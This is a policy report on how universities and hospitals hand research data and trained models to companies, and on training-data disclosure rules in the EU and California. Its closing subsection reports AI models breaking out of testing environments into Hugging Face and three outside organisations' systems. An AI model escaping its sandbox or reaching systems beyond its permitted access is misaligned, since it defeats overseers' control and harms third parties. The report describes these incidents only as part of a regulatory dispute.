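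### UK Biobank's warning about weights

After the sale listings of April 2026, UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) briefly addressed AI. The committee saw "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participant-level data to reproduce that data, and asked for an expedited review.

UK Biobank's own rule prohibits researchers from sharing a model that could reproduce records, so if the committee is right about trained models in general, researchers would be allowed to share almost none of them. The test results suggest that the committee's statement is too broad. A risk score with a dozen coefficients can't reproduce 400,000 histories, but a very large model fine-tuned on a small group might reproduce much of that group's data.

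The warning also affects the planned output check. An inspector can recognise a table with one row per volunteer, but can't tell by looking at a file of weights whether it contains memorised records. File size doesn't help much, because a small file can hold a capable model. Someone would have to run extraction and membership tests on each model before it left, and decide what results were good enough.

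### Delphi-2M

Delphi-2M is a good test of the UK Biobank rule because it is both a predictor and a generator. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues trained it on the records of 402,799 UK Biobank volunteers (*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, 2025). It uses a person's past diagnoses, sex, weight, smoking and drinking to predict the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. Its average AUC for the next diagnosis was about 0.76 on volunteers left out of its training data.

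The researchers then applied the model, without changing any weights, to registry data on 1.93 million Danes. Its average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar British test. Several of the researchers worked at Danish institutions, so this was scientific validation within the team, not a sale. But it shows how much of the model's value is in the weights, since nobody needed the British records to use them in Denmark.

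Delphi-2M generates a medical history by drawing at random from its own predictions. Suppose it gives a 60-year-old a yearly rate of 0.02 for diabetes, 0.01 for a heart attack and 0.07 for everything else combined. The total is 0.1, so the next diagnosis will come after ten years on average, and there is a 20% chance that it will be diabetes. The software draws a date and a diagnosis with those odds, adds them to the history, calculates new rates and repeats the process. It can start from birth and produce an invented person's entire medical history.

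Shmatko and colleagues present the model's ability to invent health histories as a benefit for privacy. The invented histories resembled the training data no more closely than real histories from other volunteers did. A second model, trained only on 400,000 invented histories, reached an average AUC of 0.74, so other developers might use invented histories in place of personal records.

Under UK Biobank's rule, the same result counts against sharing the model. The exception covers synthetic records as well as actual ones, and the better the synthetic records are, the closer the model comes to giving its user the equivalent of the real data. On a plain reading, the team may license Delphi-2M's architecture to an unapproved company but not the trained model. UK Biobank's stated aims include preventing people from getting its data, "or its equivalent", without applying, which weakens the argument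 that "equivalent" refers only to records close enough to identify a volunteer.

Offering a company only the predictions wouldn't entirely solve this. A customer who can see all of Delphi-2M's predicted rates can sample from them to generate histories without the team's help. The team would have to keep the weights itself and sell a narrow service, such as one that returned only a patient's risk of heart disease.

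Privacy is probably the smaller problem here. Delphi-2M has 2.2 million parameters, or about five and a half per volunteer in the training set, which is far too few to store everyone's history. It could still have stored a few unusual ones. The researchers' comparison doesn't rule this out, because they generated the histories from birth, whereas an attacker might start with ten diagnoses they already knew a neighbour had.

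Shmatko and colleagues name healthcare providers, policymakers and insurers as possible users. They have in mind regional disease forecasts, not premiums for individuals. After the 2023 row about insurers, some volunteers would object even to that. UK Biobank's AI rule wouldn't resolve their objection, because it depends on what a model can reveal, not on who uses it.

### AlphaGenome Atlas

In September 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released a database of predictions about human DNA, free for non-commercial use and with commercial access to follow. UK Biobank featured prominently in the publicity, but the published accounts don't support the conclusion that the company had trained a model on volunteers' genomes and was about to sell it.

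The AlphaGenome Atlas database predicts what each of the 9 billion possible single-letter changes in the human genome would do inside cells. The predictions come mainly from AlphaGenome, a model Google DeepMind trained on human and mouse genomes. According to Fortune (2026), the company ran the model across a reference genome and compared each letter with the three alternatives. Those steps don't require anyone's medical records.

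Volunteers' data was used at two other points. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) describes a test by Gareth Hawkes of the University of Exeter, who applied the predictions to the whole genomes of more than 54,000 UK Biobank participants. By grouping rare variants by their predicted effects, he found 22% more links between traits and the parts of the genome that don't code for proteins. In a second analysis, he used the predictions to find 19 regions associated with body mass index. Fortune reports that the Atlas scores more than 100 million insertions and deletions seen in databases including UK Biobank and All of Us, an American cohort. A list of variants found among the volunteers is summary data, although UK Biobank restricts the publication of very small counts.

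The rule on trained models may apply to a summary score in the Atlas that combines AlphaGenome with AlphaMissense, an earlier model of changes to proteins. It would apply if Google DeepMind used participant-level records from UK Biobank to combine them, but the company didn't specify in its announcement what data it used. AlphaGenome itself predicts the effects of DNA sequences and doesn't write new ones, so the attack that worked on Evo 2 wouldn't work on it.

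Drug companies and other commercial users will have to license the Atlas. Google DeepMind plans to offer it through Google Cloud, but had published no prices when it announced the database. The UK Biobank test will help sell it by showing customers that its predictions let researchers find things in real genomes that they would otherwise miss. UK Biobank's rule on weights doesn't cover this kind of contribution to a commercial product. Hawkes must publish his findings and return his results for other researchers to use, while Google will collect the licence fees.

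## How do universities and hospitals transfer data and models to companies, and what do the records show?

Google DeepMind owns AlphaGenome, so it can license the Atlas without a university's help. A company that wants data or a model from a university or hospital has to make a deal, usually with the institution's technology transfer office. These offices developed their practices by handling inventions, and the public records of their work are still mostly about them.

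### How an invention reaches a company

In the United States the procedure comes from the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which lets universities own the inventions they make with federal grants. Suppose that a chemist with such a grant discovers a drug:

1. The chemist describes it to the technology transfer office in an invention disclosure.
2. The university tells the agency that paid for the work within two months, and then has up to two years to decide whether to keep ownership.
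3. If it keeps ownership, it applies for a patent.
4. The office licenses the patent to a company in return for fees, royalties or shares.
5. The university gives the chemist part of the income and spends the rest, after costs, on research or education.

The government keeps a royalty-free licence to the invention. A 2024 appeal ruling suggests this licence can cover work done before the grant began, according to Crowell & Moring's *Federal Circuit Hints at the Scope of Government's License Rights* (2024).

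If no existing company wants the invention, the researchers may found a spin-out company, and the university takes shares in it. A company can also pay for work in a university laboratory (sponsored research), which often gives it the first chance to license the results, or it can sign a data agreement. Hospitals can't copyright patient data, but they control access to it, and *Patients and generative AI* describes them as negotiating almost as if they owned it.

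### Why the statistics miss data

The Bayh-Dole Act covers patentable inventions. A dataset of a million eye scans isn't an invention, and the weights of a trained model generally aren't patentable, so a university can send either to a company without filing an invention disclosure.

The main American survey of technology transfer, run each year by the professional association AUTM, does not identify data licences separately. It covers disclosures, patents, licences and new companies at universities and hospitals, and recently counted about 25,000 disclosures a year. AUTM tells institutions not to count material transfer agreements as licences. An institution could report a paid dataset licence, but it would be counted with thousands of others and not identified as a data licence. The British equivalent, the Higher Education Business and Community Interaction survey, also counts disclosures,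 patents, licences and spin-outs, and has no heading for patient records or training data.

Contracts are the best source of information about data deals. In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, began giving DeepMind patient records for an app that warns doctors about kidney injury. The app was for patient care, so the trust wasn't relying on a research exemption. The two organisations said publicly that the purpose was managing kidney injury, but *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* found that their eight-page agreement also allowed tools for diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems".

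British public bodies must answer freedom of information requests, though they can withhold commercially sensitive details. Business Insider's *The NHS refused to reveal how much it's paying Google's DeepMind* reports that the Royal Free withheld such details when asked what it was paying for DeepMind's services. Private American universities and companies generally don't have to answer these requests, so evidence about them usually comes from lawsuits, tax filings or staff who talk to journalists.

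The known deals became public because someone sued or complained to a reporter, or because the parties wanted publicity, so they are an unrepresentative sample. They are good evidence of the terms that institutions have accepted, but not of how common those terms are.

### The University of Chicago and Google

In December 2016 the University of Chicago agreed to give Google the hospital records of every adult it had treated from January 2010 to June 2016. Google wanted to train models that predict readmissions and other medical events. The agreement became public because Matt Dinerstein, an inpatient there in June 2015, attached it to a lawsuit against both organisations. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2020) of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois sets out its terms.

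The University of Chicago removed names and other direct identifiers from the records but left in treatment dates and doctors' free-text notes. The University of California, San Francisco, which supplied records for the same study, did not include dates or notes. The Chicago agreement called the records a limited data set, which can include dates under HIPAA. The researchers published their results in early 2018 and reported that ethics boards had approved the work.

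Google gave the university "a nonexclusive, perpetual license" to use the trained models and their predictions for internal non-commercial research. The university therefore couldn't sell the models or, on a plain reading, use them to treat its own patients.

Dinerstein argued that this licence was a payment and the transfer therefore a sale. The hospital's privacy notice had promised to get patients' written permission before selling their medical information. But he had signed an admission form acknowledging that research on his records might have commercial value and that he wouldn't share in it. The two documents conflict only if the transfer was a sale rather than a research collaboration.

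He also argued that Google could identify patients by matching treatment dates with their phones' location data, but he didn't allege that it had done so.

In September 2020, District Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer dismissed the case. She let Dinerstein argue that the university had broken a contract with him, though she thought it a close call. His claims failed because, as *Patient data ownership* explains, he couldn't point to a law that made the records his property or show that their use had harmed him.

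In July 2023, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason, holding that Dinerstein lacked standing because he hadn't suffered the kind of injury that lets someone sue in federal court. According to a summary by the legal research company Midpage (2023), the judges held that a broken promise doesn't give someone standing without concrete harm, and that Google's gain didn't amount to a loss for Dinerstein. They considered the risk of re-identification too speculative, partly because Google had promised in the agreement not to attempt it.

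The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023), called the ruling a major win for hospitals' privacy compliance officers. The win is narrower than that, because the appeal judges never decided whether a licence to a model counts as payment for the records used to build it. But the ruling leaves patients with little leverage. They can't sue under HIPAA, which government regulators enforce, and they can't easily sue in federal court for breach of a hospital's promises unless they can show that they lost something.

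### Moorfields and DeepMind

In 2016, Moorfields Eye Hospital in London agreed to share about a million scans of the back of the eye with DeepMind, along with diagnoses, treatments and patients' ages. The hospital didn't ask patients individually for consent, but they could opt out of future research by email. In its question-and-answer page, *Google DeepMind*, the hospital says consent wasn't necessary because researchers couldn't identify anyone. Its research department approved the project through a procedure for anonymised data, so the hospital relied more on anonymisation than on a research exemption.

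DeepMind could use the scans only for research on machine learning and eye disease, and couldn't link them to other data. At the end of the five-year project, it had to destroy its copies and certify to the hospital that it had done so. These terms didn't apply to the models, which could still exist after the scans were destroyed. Moorfields expected that developers might link the models to other datasets, both to treat patients and to improve the models.

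In August 2018 the partners reported that their system recommended the right referral for more than 50 eye diseases 94% of the time, which matched leading specialists. Moorfields Eye Hospital's *DeepMind Updates* (2019) lists what the hospital would get:

- free use of any approved product at all 30 of its sites, for an initial five years
- ownership of the database that DeepMind had cleaned and labelled, which nine other studies were already using
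- use of the trained model for non-commercial research.

DeepMind had also paid Moorfields Eye Hospital £110,000 by August 2017, according to the response to an information request reported in Laser Focus World's *Google DeepMind is funding NHS research at Moorfields Eye Hospital* (2017).

Free use could have been worth far more than the cash. Moorfields was doing more than 5,000 of these scans a week, so at a guessed price of £5 a scan, free use of a commercial product would save the hospital about £1.3 million a year. But the promise depended on clinical trials and regulatory approval, as DeepMind (2018) said at the time. Google Health took over the agreements in 2019, and there's no public sign that it ever sold such a product, so the free period has probably never started. The database was the safer part of the deal because it didn't depend on anyone's commercial plans.

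In May 2025 Moorfields Eye Hospital launched a company called Cascader with University College London's eye institute and Topcon Healthcare, which makes eye-imaging equipment. The hospital's *New company launched to advance AI-driven eyecare* (2025) says Cascader will bring to patients algorithms that the hospital and the university had until then used only for research. The company will have support from INSIGHT, a Moorfields-led collection of more than 35 million retinal images, and will first target macular disease. *AI eye imaging innovation could improve disease diagnosis* (2025), from the university's technology transfer company, UCLB, traces Cascader's origins to the DeepMind project and to RETFound, a general model of retinal images published in 2023.

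The NIHR Moorfields Biomedical Research Centre describes RETFound as available to other researchers for non-commercial use. Such a restriction doesn't stop a model's owners from licensing it commercially to their own company, so a research-only licence can end up protecting a future product. The partners promised that revenue would benefit the NHS and patients, but they didn't announce how they had divided the shares or on what terms Cascader gets the images.

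### Memorial Sloan Kettering and Paige.AI

Paige.AI, a spin-out from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, makes software that looks for cancer in images of tissue. It launched in February 2018 with $25 million from investors and exclusive rights to use the hospital's archive of 25 million tissue slides. The archive came with decades of diagnoses by the hospital's pathologists. ProPublica, which investigated the deal with *The New York Times*, pointed out that the hospital was selling access to raw materials, whereas technology transfer usually involves selling an invention.

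Memorial Sloan Kettering described the deal differently. It said a faculty member had invented new algorithms, which it licensed to Paige, a company with the money to develop them. It also stressed that the glass slides never left the hospital. Paige received only digital images and diagnostic data without patient identifiers. Both descriptions are accurate, but licensing the algorithms doesn't explain why Paige needed exclusive rights to the archive.

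The hospital received about 9% of the company. The founders were Norman Selby, who sat on the hospital board's executive committee; David Klimstra, who chaired the pathology department; and Thomas Fuchs, who ran one of its laboratories. All three held shares, and three more board members invested. The hospital didn't commission an independent valuation of the archive or invite competing bids.

Hospital officials told ProPublica that board members had invested only after outsiders declined. "We were desperate," said Richard Beattie, the board's honorary chairman. But Klimstra had told colleagues that Google had approached the hospital twice about the slides and been turned down. Beattie denied that there had been serious talks. If Klimstra was right, at least one other company wanted the archive, and an auction might have shown what it was worth. American law doesn't require a charity to hold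 an auction, but a charity that deals with its own insiders must be able to show that they didn't get preferential treatment.

Klimstra said an ethics board had approved the project, and that the hospital would remove all personal health information for patients who hadn't consented to sharing. Usually 30 to 40% of patients haven't consented, according to the hospital's head of technology development. American rules on de-identified data allow this, so refusing consent didn't keep a patient's slides out of the company's product.

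The pathologists also complained, because the company depended on diagnoses they and their predecessors had written over 60 years, and some of them learned of the deal from the internet. Klimstra promised to give up his shares, but the company kept its licence. Memorial Sloan Kettering then barred its board members from investing directly in its start-ups, and made the ban formal in January 2019, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Memorial Sloan Kettering bars top executives from pharma boards*.

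Paige later developed the first AI pathology product that American regulators cleared. In August 2025 the health-data company Tempus (2025) announced that it was buying Paige for $81.25 million, mostly in Tempus shares. Tempus emphasised Paige's dataset of almost 7 million digital slide images, which it plans to use for a very large cancer model.

At that price, a 9% stake would be worth $7.3 million, or about 29 cents for each slide in the archive. The hospital probably got less from that stake, because new shares usually dilute earlier ones and later investors often get their money back first. Paige had raised more than $220 million by 2021, according to MedTech Dive. However, the hospital may have bought more shares, and its pathology department received research funding under the licence.

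The NYS Science & Technology Law Center, a legal clinic at Syracuse University, says the exclusive licence lasts eight years. If it started in 2017 or 2018, it would end in 2025 or 2026. Tempus didn't say in its announcement whether it could keep using the images after that, or whether the hospital had to approve the transfer. Any models that Paige trained on the images would presumably remain.

### Student papers at the University of Michigan

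In February 2024 an AI researcher posted a screenshot of a sponsored LinkedIn message in which an outside vendor, Catalyst Research Alliance, offered University of Michigan data for training language models. The offer covered 829 student papers and 85 hours of recorded academic speech, including lectures, study groups and office hours.

The university replied that student data had never been for sale. It said the vendor was new, had sent out inaccurate information, and had been told to stop. According to the university, volunteers had contributed the material under signed consent between 1997 and 2000 and in 2006 and 2007. The material contained no names, and academics had long been able to use it for free.

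The material came from two collections that linguists had built to study academic English. The speech collection's website allowed free use for study, research and teaching, but required commercial users to get permission and possibly pay. The university had therefore considered selling commercial licences for years, presumably to publishers of textbooks and language tests. This doesn't prove that it approved the AI offer, but the vendor was probably hired to sell something, though no buyer has come forward.

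Students who signed a form in 1998 can't have expected a chatbot to be trained on their office-hours conversations. The wording of that form determines whether they agreed to any commercial use.

Other universities are considering similar sales more openly. *Working Group on Scholarly Content & Generative AI* (Schneider, Zimmerman and Curylo, 2026) describes the debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where publishing units see AI licences as a possible source of income at a time of tight budgets. MIT requires its students' theses to be public, and some authors have told its libraries they fear that companies will train on their theses without consent or payment.

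Authors would receive little from AI licensing. Cambridge University Press offers book authors 20% of its AI licensing income. Schneider and colleagues calculate that a $5 million deal covering the roughly 141,000 titles it published from 2014 to 2024 would pay authors about $7 per title. Journal article authors generally get nothing.

### Chatbot Arena becomes a company

The people who use a research project can also create its value. In spring 2023, students and professors at the University of California, Berkeley, and partner universities launched Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two unnamed AI models a question and vote for the better answer. The votes are used to rank the models, much as game results are used to rank chess players. Developers soon began citing the ranking when they launched new models.

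One of the project's first models, Vicuna, was a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, which Meta had licensed only for non-commercial research, and the project described its site as a non-commercial research preview. Users also agreed that the project could collect and publish their conversations. Those terms let companies use the published conversations, but they didn't address the project itself becoming a company.

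In 2025 the leaders of Chatbot Arena founded LMArena, which raised $100 million that year at a $600 million valuation and another $150 million in January 2026 at $1.7 billion. By then it was selling evaluations to the developers whose models it ranked. The University of California's investment office co-led the first round, so the university shares in any profit as an investor, whether or not it received anything for the research.

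Many voters probably considered free access to expensive models a fair exchange for the data that developers received. A team led by researchers at Cohere, itself an AI developer, estimated in 2025 that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of LMArena's data, while 83 open-weight models shared less than a third. LMArena disputed the analysis. The ranking started as neutral research and now depends on income from the companies it ranks, though there is nothing improper about an academic project becoming a company.

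### AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, passed from a company to academics. The company used public data to build it and licensed it to academics for research only.

AlphaFold 2 was trained on about 170,000 protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, an archive that scientists have filled since 1971, largely with public money. The archive puts its data in the public domain, so Google DeepMind didn't need a research exemption to use it. The archive's American operators estimate that working out a structure again would cost about $100,000 on average. At that rate, replacing the training data would cost about $17 billion.

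The company changed its terms several times:

| Date | What Google DeepMind released | Could companies use it? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | AlphaFold 2's code | Yes |
| July 2021 | AlphaFold 2's weights | No |
| January 2022 | The same weights under a new licence | Yes |
| May 2024 | AlphaFold 3, through a website with a daily limit | No |
| November 2024 | AlphaFold 3's code, and its weights for academics who apply | No |

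It also published a free database, now with more than 200 million predicted structures, that companies may use.

The 2024 restrictions came as Alphabet, Google's parent company, was building a drug-design business called Isomorphic Labs, founded in 2021. Isomorphic and Google DeepMind developed AlphaFold 3 together. In January 2024, Isomorphic announced agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis worth $82.5 million upfront and nearly $3 billion more if the projects succeed. When the journal *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 without its code, more than 1,000 scientists signed a protest letter, and Google DeepMind promised to release the code within six months. The terms still forbid training a similar model on AlphaFold 3's output.

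Google DeepMind could reasonably reply that nobody else had turned the archive into 200 million structures and given them away. The archive's founders also chose to let companies use it, and drug companies had done so for decades. The scientists object that a company can draw on a shared resource and then withhold its best work, which the public-domain terms can't prevent. Competition has limited the damage. In November 2024 researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, a model of comparable accuracy, under a licence that allows commercial use. They could do so partly because the same archive was open to them.

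### Who got what

None of these institutions has been found to have broken a research condition. In most cases either the terms allowed commercial use from the start or nobody had thought to address it.

| Case | Research exemption | What the institution got | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Chicago and Google | HIPAA's limited data set, with ethics approval | A licence to study the models | Terms allowed the research and products, unless the licence made it a sale |
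| Moorfields and DeepMind | Local approval for anonymised data | £110,000 by August 2017, a cleaned database and a promise of free use | Terms allowed both |
| Sloan Kettering and Paige.AI | Ethics approval and de-identification | About 9% of the company and research funding | Patient-data rules allowed both |
| Michigan collections | Volunteers' consent to research | No reported income | Unclear without the consent form, and no known sale |
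| Chatbot Arena | LLaMA's research-only licence at first | An investment in the company | Terms didn't address the move to a company |
| AlphaFold | None for the training data | No payment to the archive | Terms allowed both |

The Bayh-Dole Act requires universities to share royalties with inventors, and Sloan Kettering lets faculty who contributed to its licensed intellectual property share the proceeds. A patient whose scan trained a model isn't an inventor, and neither is a pathologist who labelled the scan or a volunteer who voted on chatbot answers. No patient in these cases received money, and Chicago's admission form ruled out payment.

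Paying patients individually would hardly be worth the trouble, since at 29 cents a slide, a patient with ten slides in the Sloan Kettering archive would have earned less than $3. A hospital can do more for patients by negotiating a lower price, free use of the product or money for research. Moorfields asked for free use, but only for itself, so a patient with the same disease at another NHS hospital would have depended on that hospital paying for the product.

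## Can outsiders tell what research material is in a frontier model, and who answers for it?

Outsiders usually can't tell what research material is in a frontier model. Moorfields knows what it gave DeepMind because a contract lists it, but developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) combine material from thousands of sources and rarely publish a list. The EU and California now require descriptions of training data, but developers can comply with most of these rules without naming a research-only dataset or a component trained on biobank records.

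### How datasets lose their labels

The record of where training data came from can be lost without anyone hiding it. In 2020 EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, released the Pile, which merged 22 collections of text, including biomedical papers, court opinions and Books3, a set of roughly 197,000 pirated books. Each document was labeled with its source. But a model learns only from the text, so a developer who mixes the Pile with other material has no technical reason to keep the labels.

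Filtering removes more of the record. For GPT-3, OpenAI reduced 45 terabytes of web text to 570 gigabytes, using a program that favoured pages resembling collections such as Wikipedia, and it didn't publish a list of the pages it kept. Developers also delete duplicates. If a journal article appears both in a university collection under research terms and on somebody's personal website, the software may keep the website's copy, leaving the article in the training data with no trace of the research terms.

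Developers also rename datasets. OpenAI called two of GPT-3's sources "Books1" and "Books2" and never explained what they contained. During a lawsuit by authors, its lawyers disclosed that the company had deleted both datasets and that the two researchers who made them had left.

Synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, is the hardest to trace. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as models the company used to generate training data for GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-5.4 had learned from a research-only dataset, some of what it learned could have reached GPT-6 Astra, even if the dataset itself hadn't. An outsider would have to check the training data of all three older models, and then that of any models that generated data for them.

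### Common Crawl

Common Crawl, an American non-profit, has archived the web since 2007 and makes the archive available for free. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, found that at least 30 of 47 language models released between 2019 and 2023 used a filtered version of the archive, and that it supplied more than 80% of GPT-3's training text.

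Common Crawl doesn't limit its archive to research use or rely on a research exemption. Its founder, Gil Elbaz, was already relying on fair use in 2012, according to extracts in beSpacific's *The Nonprofit Doing the AI Industry’s Dirty Work*. The researcher Dallas Card records that its early terms of use forbade users to violate others' intellectual property. Each user was therefore responsible for deciding what was lawful. Baio's criticism of data laundering fits this arrangement well, since there is no research-only condition to break.

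In November 2025 *The Atlantic* published Alex Reisner's investigation of Common Crawl. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, he found that the archive contains millions of articles that readers normally have to pay for. Many news sites send the full article to every browser, then run a script that hides it from non-subscribers. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run the script, so it stores the full text. Reisner also found that Common Crawl's public search tool wrongly showed "no captures" for more than 1,000 web domains whose pages were in the archive.

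Common Crawl's executive director replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), denying that the organisation goes behind paywalls or has lied to publishers. He wrote that its crawler never logs in or evades restrictions, and that it obeys robots.txt, the file where a site's owner lists what crawlers may not visit. The two accounts of paywalls are compatible, because a crawler that ignores a paywall script hasn't broken into anything, although publishers clearly didn't intend to give it the article.

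Skrenta's explanation of removals is harder to accept. He says Common Crawl can't edit its old files without damaging them, so it leaves the material out of later crawls and hides it from the search tools. But *The New York Times*, which asked for removal in July 2023, told Reisner it understood that Common Crawl had "deleted the majority of the Times's content", as PPC Land reports. If nobody can edit the files, the older articles are still there, and the newspaper either misunderstood Common Crawl or was told something untrue. Deleting the articles wouldn't have removed them from copies developers already had.

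The funding looks less suspicious than the removals. Elbaz's family foundation paid for almost everything for about 15 years, and in 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic each gave $250,000. Skrenta says company donations cover a small fraction of costs and give donors no influence over what Common Crawl collects. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on the archive three years before its donation, so it didn't need to pay for access.

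Despite these complaints, Common Crawl is one of the easier sources to investigate, because anyone can download a crawl and look for their own pages. The Mozilla Foundation notes that the *Times* used the archive as evidence in its lawsuit against OpenAI. The newspaper could not have searched a private collection of the same pages. But Common Crawl publishes a new crawl every month or two, so an outsider also needs to know which ones a developer used.

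### What the EU makes developers disclose

Since 2 August 2025, anyone placing a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market has had to publish a summary of its training content. Developers of older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the rules. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, gained the power to enforce the requirement in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

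The template requires different amounts of detail for different sources:

- **Public datasets.** Developers must name a free, downloadable dataset if it makes up more than 3% of the public data they used for one type of content, such as text or video.
- **Private datasets from third parties.** Developers must name these only if they are already publicly known, and otherwise describe them in general terms. If the rights holders licensed the data commercially, developers need only state that such licences exist and which types of content they cover.
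- **Web pages the developer crawled.** Developers must list the largest 10% of the domains they used, by amount of content.
- **Synthetic data.** Developers must name the general-purpose models that generated it, if those are on the market, and describe any others.

A developer that used HD-VILA-100M, Microsoft's research-only video dataset of about 370,000 hours, would have to name it unless the developer's public video data totalled more than 12 million hours. The template has no field for licence terms, so readers would have to find the ban on commercial use themselves.

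A component trained on biobank records would be much harder to spot. If the developer obtained the records privately, it could describe them as personal data about health without naming the biobank. If it used a disease model like Delphi-2M to generate synthetic medical histories, it would have to describe that model. It would have to describe the model's training data only if it knew what the data was and people needed the information to exercise their rights. A biobank has little chance of recognising its own data from such a description.

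The AI Office checks whether developers have completed the template properly. It doesn't check whether a particular work is in the training data, and copyright and data-protection law still govern whether the developer collected the data lawfully.

### What three developers have published

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family. Both are from July 2026. OpenAI published its summary that September.

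| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets named | Common Crawl, for text | Common Crawl | None |
| Other public datasets | Scientific, image-text, speech and video datasets from public repositories | Mathematical and image-caption data, and "specialized datasets" from sites like GitHub and Hugging Face | Data from the educational, government, legal and research sectors |
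| Private third-party datasets | "a diverse set of domains and contexts" | "diverse domains and content types" | Educational materials, scientific reasoning and mathematics |
| Models that generated synthetic data | Three named GPT models, plus unnamed internal and third-party ones | Unnamed language, vision and speech models, some of them unreleased | The Gemini 3 family, and possibly internal models |

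None of the three developers names an academic dataset or mentions research-only terms. Academic material is clearly present in some form, since OpenAI lists academic and research repositories first among the sites it crawled. But a paper on a public website may have been posted under any terms.

OpenAI says it used public datasets of images, video and audio but names none of them, which is hard to reconcile with the 3% rule. If every dataset was below the threshold, OpenAI must have used at least 34 of each type, none much bigger than the rest. That is possible, but it seems more likely that OpenAI read the rule loosely. OpenAI also says its own crawling began around March 2013, almost three years before it was founded, and doesn't explain the date.

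The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the summaries. AIAL reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that developers rarely state which version of Common Crawl they used, that none had listed the domains they crawled, and that no summary mentioned any data source then at issue in a lawsuit. Its running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries, along with 46 models that AIAL thinks should have a summary but don't. Those 46 include two of the three versions of GPT-5.6, a model that helped train GPT-6 Astra.

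OpenAI, Anthropic and Google get C or C+ for transparency on the tracker. Apertus, a Swiss academic model, gets an A, and models from the French company Pleias get an A or A+. These developers chose openly available data from the start, so they had little reason not to name their sources, but their summaries show that a developer can fill in the template properly.

### The code of practice

Developers of general-purpose models must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a standard way to show that they do. OpenAI and Anthropic report that they have signed it.

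The first draft, from November 2024, would have required developers to make copyright checks before signing a contract for a third party's data. The third draft, from March 2025, reduced this to reasonable efforts to find out whether whoever crawled the data had obeyed robots.txt. The final text contains neither duty. Signatories promise to behave properly when they crawl the web themselves, reduce the risk of infringing outputs and give copyright owners a contact for complaints.

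Neither draft would have made research terms public, but a developer that had to ask a dataset's maker how it collected the material would probably have learned of any research terms too. Under the final code, a developer can download the dataset without asking.

### California's law

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. They must name the datasets' sources or owners and state whether they bought or licensed the data and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information.

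On paper this is a better test than the EU's, because the duty to name sources or owners has no 3% threshold and doesn't exclude private datasets. A developer that followed it strictly would have to name Microsoft if it used HD-VILA-100M, or UK Biobank if it used volunteers' records. But the law doesn't require developers to disclose the conditions the owners set. California's definition of personal information also excludes de-identified data, so a developer using coded health records could often answer that it had used no personal information.

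Companies have interpreted "high-level" loosely. Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* criticises both Anthropic's notice and the law, which it says requires some unimportant details, such as when a dataset was first used, but omits other details. In a privacy notice, Anthropic divides third-party datasets into those it buys, those that are openly available and those it gets by agreement. *How was your training data acquired*, from the writing software company QuillBot, comes closest to discussing research data. It says QuillBot downloaded public datasets from sites whose data "academic and industry teams" use, but names neither the sites nor the datasets.

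### The AI Act's own research exemptions

The AI Act, which sets the EU's disclosure duties, also contains research exemptions. Article 2(6), in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes models that someone develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes any research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. Under the recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this exemption also covers research aimed at a product. A company preparing a commercial release can therefore use Article 2(8) as fully as a university can, which isn't true of the copyright exception for research organisations.

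The second exemption ends when the developer places the model on the market, that is, first supplies it in the EU for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Academics can do this without noticing. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who post models on GitHub or Hugging Face alongside their papers may become subject to the Act.

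For training data, the exemption mostly delays disclosure. A developer can spend a year collecting and combining datasets without telling anyone, but the summary it publishes on release must cover every stage of training. The larger gap is that a developer needs no summary for a model it never puts on the market, even if it uses that model to generate training data for one it releases. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they used unreleased models this way, but neither describes the data those models were trained on.

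#### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first dispute about these exemptions concerns safety tests. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during testing, and Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the first request covered three topics, including whether developers test models in environments they can't break out of. Training data wasn't among the topics that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, listed publicly.

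黃 (2026), in *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*, reports a disagreement over whether the Act covers the incidents. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, thinks the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official says the Commission won't enforce the rules during testing, but argues that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as it did here because Hugging Face has European customers.

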